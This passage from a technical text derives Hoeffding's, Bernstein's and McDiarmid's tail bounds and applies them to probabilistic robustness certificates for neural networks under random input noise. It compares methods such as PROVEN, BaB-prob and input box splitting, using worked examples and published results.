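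The inequality can also bound the failure probability for a fixed threshold. If the margin has the weights of the running example and a clean value of 0.5, no worst-case guarantee is possible, but Hoeffding's inequality with $t = 0.5$ limits the probability of a flip to $e^{-159}$, less than $10^{-69}$. A bound this small depends entirely on the independence assumption, and a modest correlation between the pixels could make it wrong by many orders of magnitude.

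### Bernstein's bound

Hoeffding's bound is the same whether the noise always moves a pixel by the full radius or almost never moves it. *Mathematics of Data Science* illustrates this weakness with rare corruption. As the corruption probability $p$ decreases, the sum stays closer to zero, but the bound does not change.

Bernstein's bound takes account of $p$ through the variance. It needs two numbers. The first is the variance of $S$, which for independent noise is the sum of the separate variances. The second is the largest contribution that any single input can make:

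$$V = \sum_i a_i^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\eta_i), \qquad M = \varepsilon \max_i |a_i| = \varepsilon \|a\|_\infty.$$

The derivation returns to the third step of Chernoff's method. Let $X = a_i\eta_i$ have variance $v_i$, and expand the exponential as a power series:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big] = 1 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[X] + \sum_{k=2}^{\infty} \frac{\lambda^k\, \mathbb{E}[X^k]}{k!}.$$

The second term is zero because the mean is zero. For $k \ge 2$, we can write $X^k$ as $X^{k-2} X^2$. The first factor is at most $M^{k-2}$ in absolute value and the second has mean $v_i$, so $\mathbb{E}[X^k] \le M^{k-2} v_i$.

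The textbook sums the resulting series exactly, which leads first to a slightly sharper result called Bennett's inequality. A simple estimate gives a more convenient formula. Since $k! \ge 2 \cdot 3^{k-2}$ for every $k \ge 2$, a geometric series bounds the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big] \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\lambda^2 v_i}{2} \sum_{k=2}^{\infty} \Big(\frac{\lambda M}{3}\Big)^{k-2} = 1 + \frac{\lambda^2 v_i}{2(1 - \lambda M/3)}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < \frac{3}{M}.$$

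Because $1 + x \le e^x$, multiplying the factors adds up the variances:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda S}\big] \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda^2 V}{2(1 - \lambda M/3)}\Big).$$

Now set $e^{-\lambda t}$ times this expression equal to $\delta$ and solve for $t$. With $L = \ln(1/\delta)$,

$$t = \frac{L}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda V}{2(1 - \lambda M/3)}.$$

To find the best $\lambda$, write $1/\lambda = M/3 + s$ with $s > 0$. The formula becomes

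$$t = \frac{ML}{3} + Ls + \frac{V}{2s}.$$

The last two terms are smallest together at $s = \sqrt{V/(2L)}$, where each equals $\sqrt{VL/2}$. The result is Bernstein's bound:

$$T_{\text{Bernstein}} = \sqrt{2V \ln(1/\delta)} + \frac{M \ln(1/\delta)}{3}.$$

Textbooks often state the inequality as a limit on the probability,

$$\Pr(S \ge t) \le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2V + \tfrac{2}{3}Mt}\Big),$$

which is very slightly weaker. For uniform noise in the running example, solving this version for $t$ gives 0.07252, compared with 0.07245 from the formula above. A cruder simplification puts 2/3 in the second term instead of 1/3. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, use that form to study how noisy labels affect learning. In the example it would give 0.0755.

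### The two terms

The first term is 4.29 times the standard deviation of $S$. It resembles Hoeffding's bound, but uses the actual standard deviation $\sqrt{V}$ instead of $\varepsilon\|a\|_2$, the largest standard deviation the radius allows.

The second term covers the possibility that a few large contributions produce most of the error. The first term alone would not be a valid bound. For example, if a single input moves the output by $M$ or $-M$, each with probability 0.5%, and otherwise has no effect, the variance is $0.01M^2$ and the first term is $0.43M$. But the error equals $M$ in 0.5% of draws, which is fifty times the permitted failure probability.

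The two terms are equal when $V = M^2 \ln(1/\delta)/18$, which is $0.51M^2$ here. For the 784 equal weights, $V/M^2$ is 261 under uniform noise, so the second term makes up only 4% of the bound. Under rare corruption, $V/M^2$ is the expected number of corrupted pixels. At a corruption rate of 1%, it is 7.84, and the second term makes up a fifth of the bound. The second term is larger than the first only if corruption affects fewer than about one pixel in 1,500.

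A single large weight also increases the second term. If one of the 784 weights rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the worst case increases only from 0.784 to 0.793, but Bernstein's bound for uniform noise increases from 0.072 to 0.104. Most of that increase comes from $M$, which becomes ten times larger, because the derivation uses the largest contribution as the bound for every input.

### The example under three noise laws

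The table gives the results for the three noise laws. The exact threshold is the smallest $T$ for which $\Pr(S > T) \le 10^{-4}$. The normal approximation treats $S$ as normal with the same variance, which puts the threshold at 3.72 standard deviations. The worst case is 0.784 in every row.

| Noise law | Standard deviation of $S$ | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Normal approximation | Exact threshold |
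|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0162 | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Random sign | 0.0280 | 0.120 | 0.123 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Rare corruption, 1% | 0.0028 | 0.120 | 0.015 | 0.0104 | 0.011 |

Knowing that the noise is uniform reduces the bound by 40%. Uniform noise has a third of the maximum variance, so the first term of Bernstein's bound is Hoeffding's bound divided by $\sqrt{3}$. With 1% corruption, the standard deviation is a tenth of the maximum, and Bernstein's bound is an eighth of Hoeffding's. Random-sign noise has the largest variance the radius allows, so the first term equals Hoeffding's bound and the second makes Bernstein's bound slightly worse.

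Bounding errors in both directions raises the bounds only slightly. With a failure probability of $0.5 \times 10^{-4}$ on each side, Hoeffding's bound becomes 0.125 and Bernstein's bound for uniform noise becomes 0.075.

The comparison in the table requires a reliable value for the variance. If a manufacturer guarantees only the limits of a sensor's error, the variance could be anything up to $\varepsilon^2$, so Hoeffding's bound is appropriate.

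### When Bernstein's bound is smaller

According to Semenova and colleagues, Bernstein's is the stronger of the two inequalities if the variance of each term is at most a twelfth of its squared range. Noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has a squared range of $4\varepsilon^2$, so its variance must be at most $\varepsilon^2/3$, which is exactly the variance of uniform noise.

Their proof concerns an average of $n$ terms with the same distribution, which corresponds to equal weights. Let each term have variance $\sigma^2$ and lie between $-M$ and $M$. Both inequalities then have the form $\exp(-t^2/D)$, with

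$$D_{\text{Hoeffding}} = 2nM^2, \qquad D_{\text{Bernstein}} = 2n\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}Mt.$$

A smaller $D$ gives a smaller probability. If $\sigma^2 \le M^2/3$, the first part of Bernstein's $D$ is at most $\tfrac{2}{3}nM^2$. The proof allows deviations $t$ up to $2nM$, the full width of the sum's range, so the second part is at most $\tfrac{4}{3}nM^2$. Their sum is at most $2nM^2$, as required.

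For symmetric noise, the condition is stricter than necessary because the sum cannot exceed $nM$, which is half the deviation that the proof allows. The second part is then at most $\tfrac{2}{3}nM^2$, so a variance of up to a sixth of the squared range is enough. At the threshold in the running example, Bernstein's bound is smaller for any variance up to about 95% of $\varepsilon^2$.

The proof has a gap when the mean of the noise is not at the midpoint of its range. It uses half the range as the largest distance from the mean, but the true largest distance is then greater. For example, the sum of 10,000 independent terms that each equal 1 with probability 0.0001 and otherwise 0 has mean 1 and reaches 15 with probability about $3.0 \times 10^{-13}$. Bernstein's formula with half the range, $M = 0.5$, gives a bound of $1.7 \times 10^{-13}$, which is below the actual probability. The correct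 value of $M$ is almost 1 and gives a valid bound of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The three noise laws in the table are symmetric, so this problem does not affect them.

The condition also does not carry over to very unequal weights. For an output with one weight of 1 and 784 weights of 0.02, again with uniform noise and a radius of 0.1, Hoeffding's bound is 0.49 and Bernstein's is 0.59, even though the variance of every input meets the condition. One can compute both bounds and keep the smaller without increasing the failure probability, because the choice is made before the noise is drawn.

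### How much slack remains

For uniform noise, Bernstein's bound of 0.072 is a fifth larger than the exact threshold of 0.060. The output error exceeds 0.072 in about 4 of every million draws, while the chosen $\delta$ allows 100. Part of this slack comes from the bound's second term and part from Markov's inequality.

For uniform noise, the second term is unnecessary. Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, describe the relevant property. A number $\sigma^2$ is a variance proxy for a mean-zero variable $X$ if

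$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 \sigma^2/2} \quad \text{for every } \lambda.$$

Any variance proxy can replace $\varepsilon^2$ in the derivation of Hoeffding's bound. The proxy is never smaller than the variance, and a variable is called strictly sub-Gaussian if the two can be equal. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) proves that uniform noise has this property. The bound for uniform noise is therefore $\sqrt{2V\ln(1/\delta)}$, or 0.069. In the example with one weight of 1, the bound falls from 0.49 to 0.28. Atouani and colleagues prove the same property for noise that takes any number of equally spaced values with equal probability, which covers some digital signals.

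When corruption is rare, the variance is too small to serve as a variance proxy. Atouani and colleagues show that a variable with the values $-\varepsilon$, 0 and $\varepsilon$ is strictly sub-Gaussian only if each outer value has a probability of at least 1/6, which means a corruption rate of at least a third. At a rate of 1%, the smallest variance proxy, calculated numerically from their definition, is about $0.094\varepsilon^2$, more than nine times the variance. The corresponding bound is 0.037, compared with Bernstein's 0.015. A variance proxy has to work for every $\lambda$, including very large ones at which the rare jumps dominate the average, while Bernstein's derivation uses only values below $3/M$.

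If the full distribution is known, one can also put its exact moment generating function into the third step of Chernoff's method and find the best $\lambda$ numerically. For 1% corruption, this reduces the bound from 0.0151 to 0.0129; the exact threshold is 0.011.

The remaining slack comes from Markov's inequality. For a normal variable, the probability of exceeding $z$ standard deviations is roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$ divided by $z\sqrt{2\pi}$, but Chernoff's method gives only the bound $e^{-z^2/2}$. At 3.72 standard deviations, the true probability is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.001. This tenfold gap raises the threshold for a probability of 0.0001 by only 15%, from 3.72 to 4.29 standard deviations. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), Hoeffding's results stood unimproved until 1995, when Talagrand sharpened two of them by inserting missing factors.

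### Why the normal approximation is not a guarantee

For uniform noise, the normal approximation agrees with the exact threshold to three decimal places. The approximation relies on the central limit theorem, under which a suitably scaled sum of independent terms approaches a normal distribution as the number of terms grows. The theorem does not bound the error for a particular number of terms, so it does not by itself guarantee a tail bound.

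The Berry–Esseen theorem does. For $n$ terms with the same distribution, it limits the difference between the true probability and the normal one to

$$0.47 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}|X|^3}{\sigma^3 \sqrt{n}}.$$

For uniform noise on 784 equally weighted inputs, the permitted difference is about 0.022. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the output error exceeds 0.060 with probability at most 0.0221, not 0.0001. Reducing the permitted difference to 0.0001 would take about 37 million inputs. The actual difference for uniform noise is far smaller, but showing this requires a separate calculation.

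When corruption is rare, the approximate threshold is too low. At a corruption rate of 1%, it is 0.0104, and the output error exceeds it with a probability of about 0.00016 instead of the intended 0.0001. At a rate of 0.1%, the approximate threshold is 0.0033, and the probability of exceeding it is about 0.0005, five times the intended value. An image then has fewer than one corrupted pixel on average, and the sum of so few jumps is not close to normal. Bernstein's bound at this rate is 0.0069, which is valid but loose, since the exact threshold is 0.004.

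## Applying the tail bound to a network enclosed by linear functions

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds apply to a weighted sum of independent errors, but the output error of a nonlinear network is not such a sum. Linear relaxation provides such a sum by producing a linear function that lies below the network's margin everywhere in the noise box. A tail bound on this function limits how often the margin can be negative. PROVEN, which Weng and colleagues published in 2019, uses this method.

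### The certificate

Let $g$ be the margin against one rival class. Suppose CROWN or a similar program has found weights $A = (A_1, \dots, A_n)$ and a constant $d$ such that

$$A \cdot z + d \;\le\; g(z) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the noise box}.$$

Whenever the linear function is positive, the margin is positive too, so

$$\Pr\big(g(x+\eta) > 0\big) \;\ge\; \Pr\big(A \cdot (x + \eta) + d > 0\big).$$

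This step holds for any noise distribution on the box, with or without independence.

Write $\mu = A \cdot x + d$ for the value of the linear function at the clean input. On the noisy input its value is $\mu + \sum_i A_i \eta_i$, which is positive unless $-\sum_i A_i\eta_i \ge \mu$. If the noise coordinates are independent and have mean zero, Hoeffding's inequality with $t = \mu$ gives

$$\Pr\big(g(x+\eta) > 0\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\varepsilon^2 \|A\|_2^2}\Big), \qquad \mu > 0.$$

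If $\mu$ is zero or negative, the method gives only the trivial lower bound of 0. Weng and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric, but Hoeffding's inequality needs only the zero mean.

A proved statement of this kind is a certificate, and the largest radius at which it holds is the certified radius. For a failure probability $\delta$, the two kinds of certificate require

$$\text{worst case: } \mu > \varepsilon \|A\|_1, \qquad \text{high probability: } \mu \ge \varepsilon \|A\|_2 \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

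The worst-case and probabilistic certificates use the same linear function, so the probabilistic one takes almost no extra computation. The function depends on the radius, because a larger box requires a new enclosure. PROVEN therefore searches for the certified radius by bisection, recomputing $A$ and $\mu$ for each candidate radius.

The linear function above the margin gives an upper bound on the probability that the margin is positive. If this function is negative at the clean input, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the margin is rarely positive. A low certificate can result from a fragile network or from a loose enclosure, and the upper bound can sometimes show that the network is fragile.

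### Conditions on the noise and the rival

In their theorem about bounded noise, Weng and colleagues limit each coordinate of the noise to $\pm\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius under test, but when describing their experiments, they limit it to plus or minus the worst-case certified radius. Taken literally, the second limit would make the percentages pointless, because noise within the worst-case radius cannot change the classification. The first limit fits their search for the largest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies the theorem, and the results below make sense only under it.

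Each certificate covers a single rival class, so a ten-class problem needs nine certificates. These share the failure probability, and the smallest of their radii applies.

PROVEN also has a version for normally distributed noise, which can be correlated between inputs. It sets each standard deviation to at most a third of the radius and treats the linear function as normally distributed. However, the linear functions enclose the network only inside the box, and with hundreds of inputs such noise usually leaves it. The resulting probability is therefore an approximation, and the paper labels it as one. Subtracting the probability that the noise leaves the box would restore the guarantee. To keep that probability below 0.00005 with 784 inputs, the box would have to extend about 5.4 standard deviations on either side of the clean input.

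### The certified radii

Weng and colleagues computed radii for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They scaled pixel values to a range of width 1 and averaged each radius over 10 images for fully connected networks and 100 for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The table gives some of these averages, with the number of layers and the units per layer for the fully connected networks.

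| Network | Worst case | 99.99% | 5% | 99.99% radius ÷ worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20, ReLU | 0.02236 | 0.03828 | 0.04009 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 0.23028 | 3.5 |
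| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.07245 | 0.07367 | 0.07370 | 1.0 |

Each percentage is the guaranteed probability, over the noise, that the rival does not overtake the predicted class. A guarantee of 99.99% corresponds to $\delta = 10^{-4}$. In the fifth row, the smooth function arctan replaces the ReLU.

For a linear margin with 784 equal weights, accepting the same failure probability would multiply the radius by 6.5. The radius grows far less for all of the networks, and the gain shrinks with depth. On MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, it falls from 76% with two layers to 47% with three and 34% with four. Weng and colleagues suggest that the linear bounds become looser and the variance increases in deeper networks.

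Weng and colleagues' 2018 preprint supports the first explanation by repeating the calculation on the same networks with Fast-Lin, the equal-slope version of linear relaxation. On the MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units, the worst-case radius was 0.02904 with Fast-Lin and 0.03158 with CROWN, or 9% larger. The radius at 99.99% was 0.03572 with Fast-Lin and 0.05560 with CROWN, or 56% larger. With four layers, accepting rare failures increased the radius by 2% with Fast-Lin and 34% with CROWN. A tighter enclosure can thus improve the probabilistic certificate much more than the worst-case one.

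### Why the radius stops growing

Lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% raises the allowed failure rate from 0.01% to 95% of draws. The multiplier $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ falls from 4.29 to 0.32, which would make the certified radius 13 times larger if the linear function did not depend on the radius. On the small MNIST network, the certified radius rises only 5%, from 0.03828 to 0.04009.

The cause is relaxation slack. To enclose each ReLU, PROVEN uses a range for its input that covers every noise vector in the box, including those that almost never occur. A larger radius widens these ranges and makes more ReLUs unstable, so the enclosing linear functions move further from the network and $\mu$ falls. The failure probability is used only in the last step, after the linear function is fixed, so once $\mu$ reaches zero, no choice of $\delta$ gives a useful certificate. For the small network,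 extrapolating the published radii to a multiplier of zero gives a radius of about 0.0402 for this limit.

The running example can reproduce the pattern. Suppose the linear lower function has 784 weights of 0.01, the clean margin is 0.5, and the slack at the clean input is $50\varepsilon^2$, a formula chosen only for illustration. Then $\mu = 0.5 - 50\varepsilon^2$.

| Guarantee | Certified radius without slack | Certified radius with slack |
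|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| 99.99% | 0.416 | 0.089 |
| 5% | 5.58 | 0.099 |

Without slack, the 5% radius exceeds the whole range of a pixel. With slack, the 99.99% radius is only 1.8 times the worst-case radius, and no radius can exceed 0.1, where $\mu$ reaches zero.

Near the ceiling, a stricter guarantee reduces the radius only slightly. In the example, dividing a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ equally among nine rival classes raises the multiplier from 4.29 to 4.78, which lowers the radius from 0.0887 to 0.0875.

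The gap between the radius and the ceiling varies by network. For the convolutional network with arctan units, the radius rises from 0.131 at 99.99% to 0.230 at 5%, so the tail bound still accounts for much of the limit on the radius at 99.99%.

### Using Bernstein's inequality instead

PROVEN uses Hoeffding's inequality, but the argument works with any tail bound for a weighted sum. The following version is a derivation from the previous section's results and does not appear in the PROVEN paper. Define $V$ and $M$ as before, with the weights $A_i$ in place of $a_i$. Bernstein's inequality with $t = \mu$ then gives

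$$\Pr\big(g(x+\eta) > 0\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mu^2}{2V + \tfrac{2}{3} M \mu}\Big), \qquad \mu > 0.$$

The published radii allow an estimate of the benefit for uniform noise on the small MNIST network. At 99.99%, Bernstein's bound reduces the multiplier from 4.29 to 2.48, plus a second term that is small if no single weight dominates. This is still larger than Hoeffding's multiplier for a 75% guarantee, which is 1.67 and gives a radius of 0.03966. A larger multiplier gives a smaller radius, so the Bernstein radius at 99.99% must be below 0.03966, a gain of less than 4%.

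Bernstein's inequality can give a tighter bound than Hoeffding's when the variance is low and the slack is moderate. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) applies it to the difference between a network and a compressed copy. In the paper's example, the single input $X$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference is at least $0.09X - 0.45$ and at most $0.03X + 0.40$. The probability that the difference stays within ±0.5 is at least 0.139 by Hoeffding's inequality and at least 0.236 by Bernstein's.

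Both figures are low because there is only one input, so no other errors can offset its error. A direct calculation from the same two lines gives 0.778, because the upper line never exceeds 0.43 and the lower line stays above −0.5 whenever $X$ exceeds −0.556. With few inputs, it is therefore better to compute the distribution of the linear function exactly. Weng and colleagues describe how to do this by convolution, which combines the distributions of the separate terms into the distribution of their sum.

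*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) derives a threshold for the margin from each inequality and requires the margin to exceed only the smaller threshold.

### Allowing rare failures inside the network

Worst-case ranges inside the network cause the ceiling, so one remedy is to let values occasionally fall outside those ranges too. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) does this for a network with normally distributed input noise. The network tests whether a statistical risk model fits the data, and the aim is to prove that the network detects a given fault with probability at least 0.95.

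CROWN bounds the input of every unit below and above by linear functions. When the noise is normal, each linear function is normally distributed, so the method can place the limits of each range 4.47 standard deviations from the mean instead of at the extremes of a box. A normal variable falls beyond a given limit with probability about 0.0000039. With two limits for each of 3,200 units, the probability that any limit fails is at most 0.025. The final linear function is allowed a further failure probability of 0.025, so the final bound holds with the required probability of at least 0.95. A refined version counts only the limits that the final bound uses.

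The same reasoning extends to bounded noise with independent coordinates, using Hoeffding's inequality for each unit. Suppose a network has 3,200 units and half of a total failure probability of $10^{-4}$ is allotted to their ranges. For a first-layer unit with 784 equal weights and weight vector $w$, the worst-case range extends $28\,\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ either side of the clean value. The probabilistic range extends only $6.1\,\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is more than four times narrower. The multiplier is 6.1 instead of 4.29 because the failure probability is now split across 6,400 limits, two per unit. In later layers, the improvement also depends on how well the linear functions enclose each unit's input.

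### Splitting ReLUs and adding probabilities

Branch and bound can remove the slack altogether. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, adapt the splitting of ReLUs to the question of whether the output $f$ is positive with at least a required probability, such as 0.95. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Enclose the network between linear functions over the whole box, and use them to find a lower and an upper bound on the probability that $f > 0$.
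2. Add the lower bounds of all current branches, and separately add their upper bounds. Answer yes if the first sum reaches the required probability, and no if the second falls below it.
3. Otherwise, take the branch with the largest gap between its bounds. Choose an unstable ReLU and split the branch into the cases where the ReLU's input is negative and where it is not.
4. Compute new linear functions and probability bounds for both cases, and return to step 2.

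A branch's probability is the chance that $f$ is positive and all the branch's conditions hold. The algorithm can add these probabilities because every noise vector belongs to exactly one branch. For the lower bound, it computes the probability that the linear functions guarantee a positive output and every condition. For the upper bound, it computes the probability that the linear functions rule out neither a positive output nor any of the conditions.

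The two-input network from the earlier section shows this effect when its output is treated as a margin and the noise is uniform over the box of radius 2. The linear lower function is −36.75 at the clean input, so PROVEN gives only the trivial lower bound of 0. The linear upper function is positive throughout the box, so the upper bound is 1.

Splitting both ReLUs in the first layer, with interval arithmetic for the range of $q_1$ and $\alpha = 0$ as before, narrows the probability to between 0.353 and 0.740. Splitting on $q_1$ as well leaves a linear function in every branch:

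| Branch | Output | Probability of this branch with $f > 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1 < 0,\ p_2 \ge 0$ | $p_2$ | 0.318 |
| $p_1 \ge 0,\ p_2 \ge 0,\ q_1 < 0$ | $2p_1 + p_2$ | 0.221 |
| $p_1 \ge 0,\ p_2 \ge 0,\ q_1 \ge 0$ | $-6p_1 + 5p_2$ | 0.065 |
| $p_2 < 0$ | $-6p_1$ or 0, never positive | 0 |

The exact probability is the sum, 0.604.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that the algorithm always reaches a correct answer in finite time for ReLU networks. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once a branch has no unstable ReLUs, its lower and upper bounds are equal. The proof gives no practical limit on the running time, since the number of branches can double with every unstable ReLU.

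The choice of which ReLU to split affects the speed. One version of the algorithm starts with ReLUs in the earliest unstable layer. The input to such a ReLU is an exact linear function within the branch, so the split adds no slack. The other version ranks ReLUs by how much a split should improve the bound on the output, and skips those for which the linear functions leave the sign of the input too uncertain. The first version did better on fully connected networks and the second on convolutional ones.

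Wang and Tsiotras tested the algorithm with normally distributed noise, a required probability of 0.95 and a limit of 120 seconds per task. They used 30 images per network and one randomly chosen rival for each image. The table shows the share of tasks that each method settled. For BaB-prob, it shows the result of the better of the two versions. PV is an earlier program that splits the input box instead of the ReLUs.

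| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers of 256 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 23% | 0% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |

PROVEN took at most 0.05 seconds per task on average, while BaB-prob averaged 65 seconds on the largest MNIST network. Wang and Tsiotras wrote their own version of PROVEN because they could not find public code for it.

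In these experiments, BaB-prob gave less certainty than the theorem. A branch's probability is the probability that several linear inequalities hold together, and Hoeffding's formula covers only a single sum. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated each branch's probability from 100,000 random samples and used Bernstein's inequality to bound the error of the total. They report confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the tasks they settled. That calculation uses estimated variances in place of the true ones and does not account for checking the result repeatedly until it passes.

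Confirming a required probability of 0.95 also takes far fewer samples than confirming 0.9999. If two branches each had probability near one half, the paper's formula would require more than 900 million samples per branch to confirm 0.9999 at the same confidence.

### Splitting the input box

Splitting the input box avoids sampling error when the noise coordinates are independent, because the probability of a box is then a product of one-dimensional probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes and use CROWN to classify each as safe, unsafe or undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. Li, Chen and colleagues choose where to split by fitting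 a decision tree to inputs sampled near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs.

On nine networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs, the final gap between the two bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076, after 47 to 386 seconds of parallel computation. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Halving a 784-dimensional input box once along every dimension would produce $2^{784}$ smaller boxes.

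Wang and Tsiotras's results show a similar dependence on the number of inputs. On ACAS Xu, PV settled 92% of the tasks and BaB-prob 48%. On CIFAR-100 networks with 3,072 inputs, PV settled 7% and BaB-prob 57%.

### Enclosing the whole output distribution

PROVEN has no way to refine its bounds, as Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, point out. Their own method bounds the entire cumulative distribution function

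$$F(y) = \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) \le y\big)$$

from below and above, and more computation brings the two bounds closer together.

For a ReLU network, the method first divides the noise box into polytopes, regions with flat sides on which the network is linear. Within each polytope $C_j$, the condition $f \le y$ cuts off a smaller polytope. Integrating the probability density $\phi$ of the noisy input over these pieces and adding the results gives

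$$F(y) = \sum_j \int_{C_j \,\cap\, \{f \le y\}} \phi(z)\, dz.$$

The method can evaluate the integrals exactly if the density is a polynomial on each of finitely many pieces of the box, as it is for uniform noise. The calculation for the two-input network gives one value of this function, $F(0) = 1 - 0.604 = 0.396$.

Other densities and activation functions require approximation. The method encloses a smooth activation function such as tanh between two piecewise linear functions. This produces one ReLU network that lies below the original everywhere in the box and another that lies above it. The method also replaces the density with two piecewise constant functions, one below it and one above it. The resulting bounds on $F$ are valid no matter how coarse these approximations are.

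Kofnov and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to $F(y)$ wherever $F$ is continuous. $F$ can jump for a ReLU network because the network may be constant on part of the box. In the two-input network, for example, the output is exactly zero on 5.7% of the box.

These bounds on $F$ give high-probability bounds on the output for every $\delta$ at once. If the lower bound on $F(y)$ is at least $1 - \delta$, the output exceeds $y$ with probability at most $\delta$. The noise does not have to be independent, since the density can describe any dependence between the inputs. For a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, however, the lower bound on $F$ must reach 0.9999, so the gap between the bounds must be very small in the tail.

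Kofnov and colleagues tested the method with one to three uncertain inputs. In one experiment, they added normal noise to one input of a network that predicts diabetes progression and has hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. The distance between the bounds averaged 0.013 over 73 cases. On networks that classify iris flowers and wines, the average distance ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076. The bounds are often much tighter where $F$ is nearly flat, so these averages do not measure the accuracy in the tails.

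In the diabetes experiment, estimates from 100 million random samples fell outside the guaranteed bounds at an average of 7 of the 20 points checked, where the bounds were more precise than the simulation.

The number of polytopes can grow on the order of $w^{nL}$ for a network with $n$ inputs and $L$ layers of at most $w$ units. Because $n$ is in the exponent, the method is practical for a few noisy inputs but not for an image in which all 784 pixels are noisy.

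## Bounds from coordinate sensitivities and Lipschitz constants

Relaxation slack limits every certificate that relies on enclosing linear functions. Some concentration inequalities apply directly to the network without these functions, and require only a limit on how strongly the output responds to each input or to all inputs together. However, they bound the distance between the output and its average under the noise, and that average can differ from the clean output.

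### McDiarmid's inequality

Suppose the noise coordinates are independent, and changing coordinate $i$ alone can change the output by at most $c_i$, wherever in the box the other coordinates lie. Write $\mu$ for the average of $f(x+\eta)$ over the noise. McDiarmid's inequality, in the one-sided form given in *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025), is

$$\Pr\big(f(x+\eta) - \mu \ge t\big) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Big).$$

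The same limit applies to downward deviations.

Let $s_i$ be the largest sensitivity coefficient of input $i$ anywhere in the box. Each coordinate covers an interval of length $2\varepsilon$, so $c_i$ is at most $2\varepsilon s_i$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$T_{\text{McDiarmid}} = \varepsilon \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\, \textstyle\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

This is Hoeffding's bound with sensitivities in place of weights. For the linear output with 784 inputs and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, it again gives 0.120. At the same $\delta$, 0.120 also bounds the distance from $\mu$ for any nonlinear function of 784 inputs whose sensitivities never exceed 0.01 in the box.

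*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) derives the inequality by revealing the coordinates one at a time. Let $D_k$ be the change in the expected output when $\eta_k$ becomes known, given the coordinates before it. These changes add up to $f(x+\eta) - \mu$. Given the earlier coordinates, $D_k$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length at most $c_k$. A general form of Hoeffding's argument, which does not need an interval centred on zero, then gives

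$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda D_k} \,\big|\, \eta_1, \dots, \eta_{k-1}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 c_k^2/8}.$$

Multiplying these limits and applying Chernoff's method completes the proof. The changes $D_k$ need not be independent, because each limit holds for any values of the earlier coordinates.

The inequality does not require a smooth function, so it covers a network that rounds its output, provided the $c_i$ include the effect of rounding. *Equivalence of concentration inequalities for linear and non-linear functions* (2010) points out that the bound does not get tighter when the function has other properties, such as convexity.

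Its main weakness is that each sensitivity $s_i$ is a maximum over the box, even if the noise almost never reaches the place where the output is that steep. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, with a radius of 2, the largest sensitivities are 27 and 14. The threshold is 261, although the output error cannot exceed 39. Two inputs are also too few for much cancellation.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful with many inputs, because different sensitivities may reach their maxima at different points. For example, if the output is the Euclidean length of the noise vector, $\|\eta\|_2$, its slope in direction $i$ is $\eta_i/\|\eta\|_2$, which approaches 1 when almost all the noise is in coordinate $i$. The squares of the slopes add up to 1, so the slopes cannot all be large at once, but the bound from McDiarmid's inequality uses 1 for each. With 784 inputs, the formula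 gives a threshold of $120\varepsilon$, while the length can never exceed $28\varepsilon$. Using the exact $c_i$, which are half as large here, still gives $60\varepsilon$.

### Using the variance of the noise

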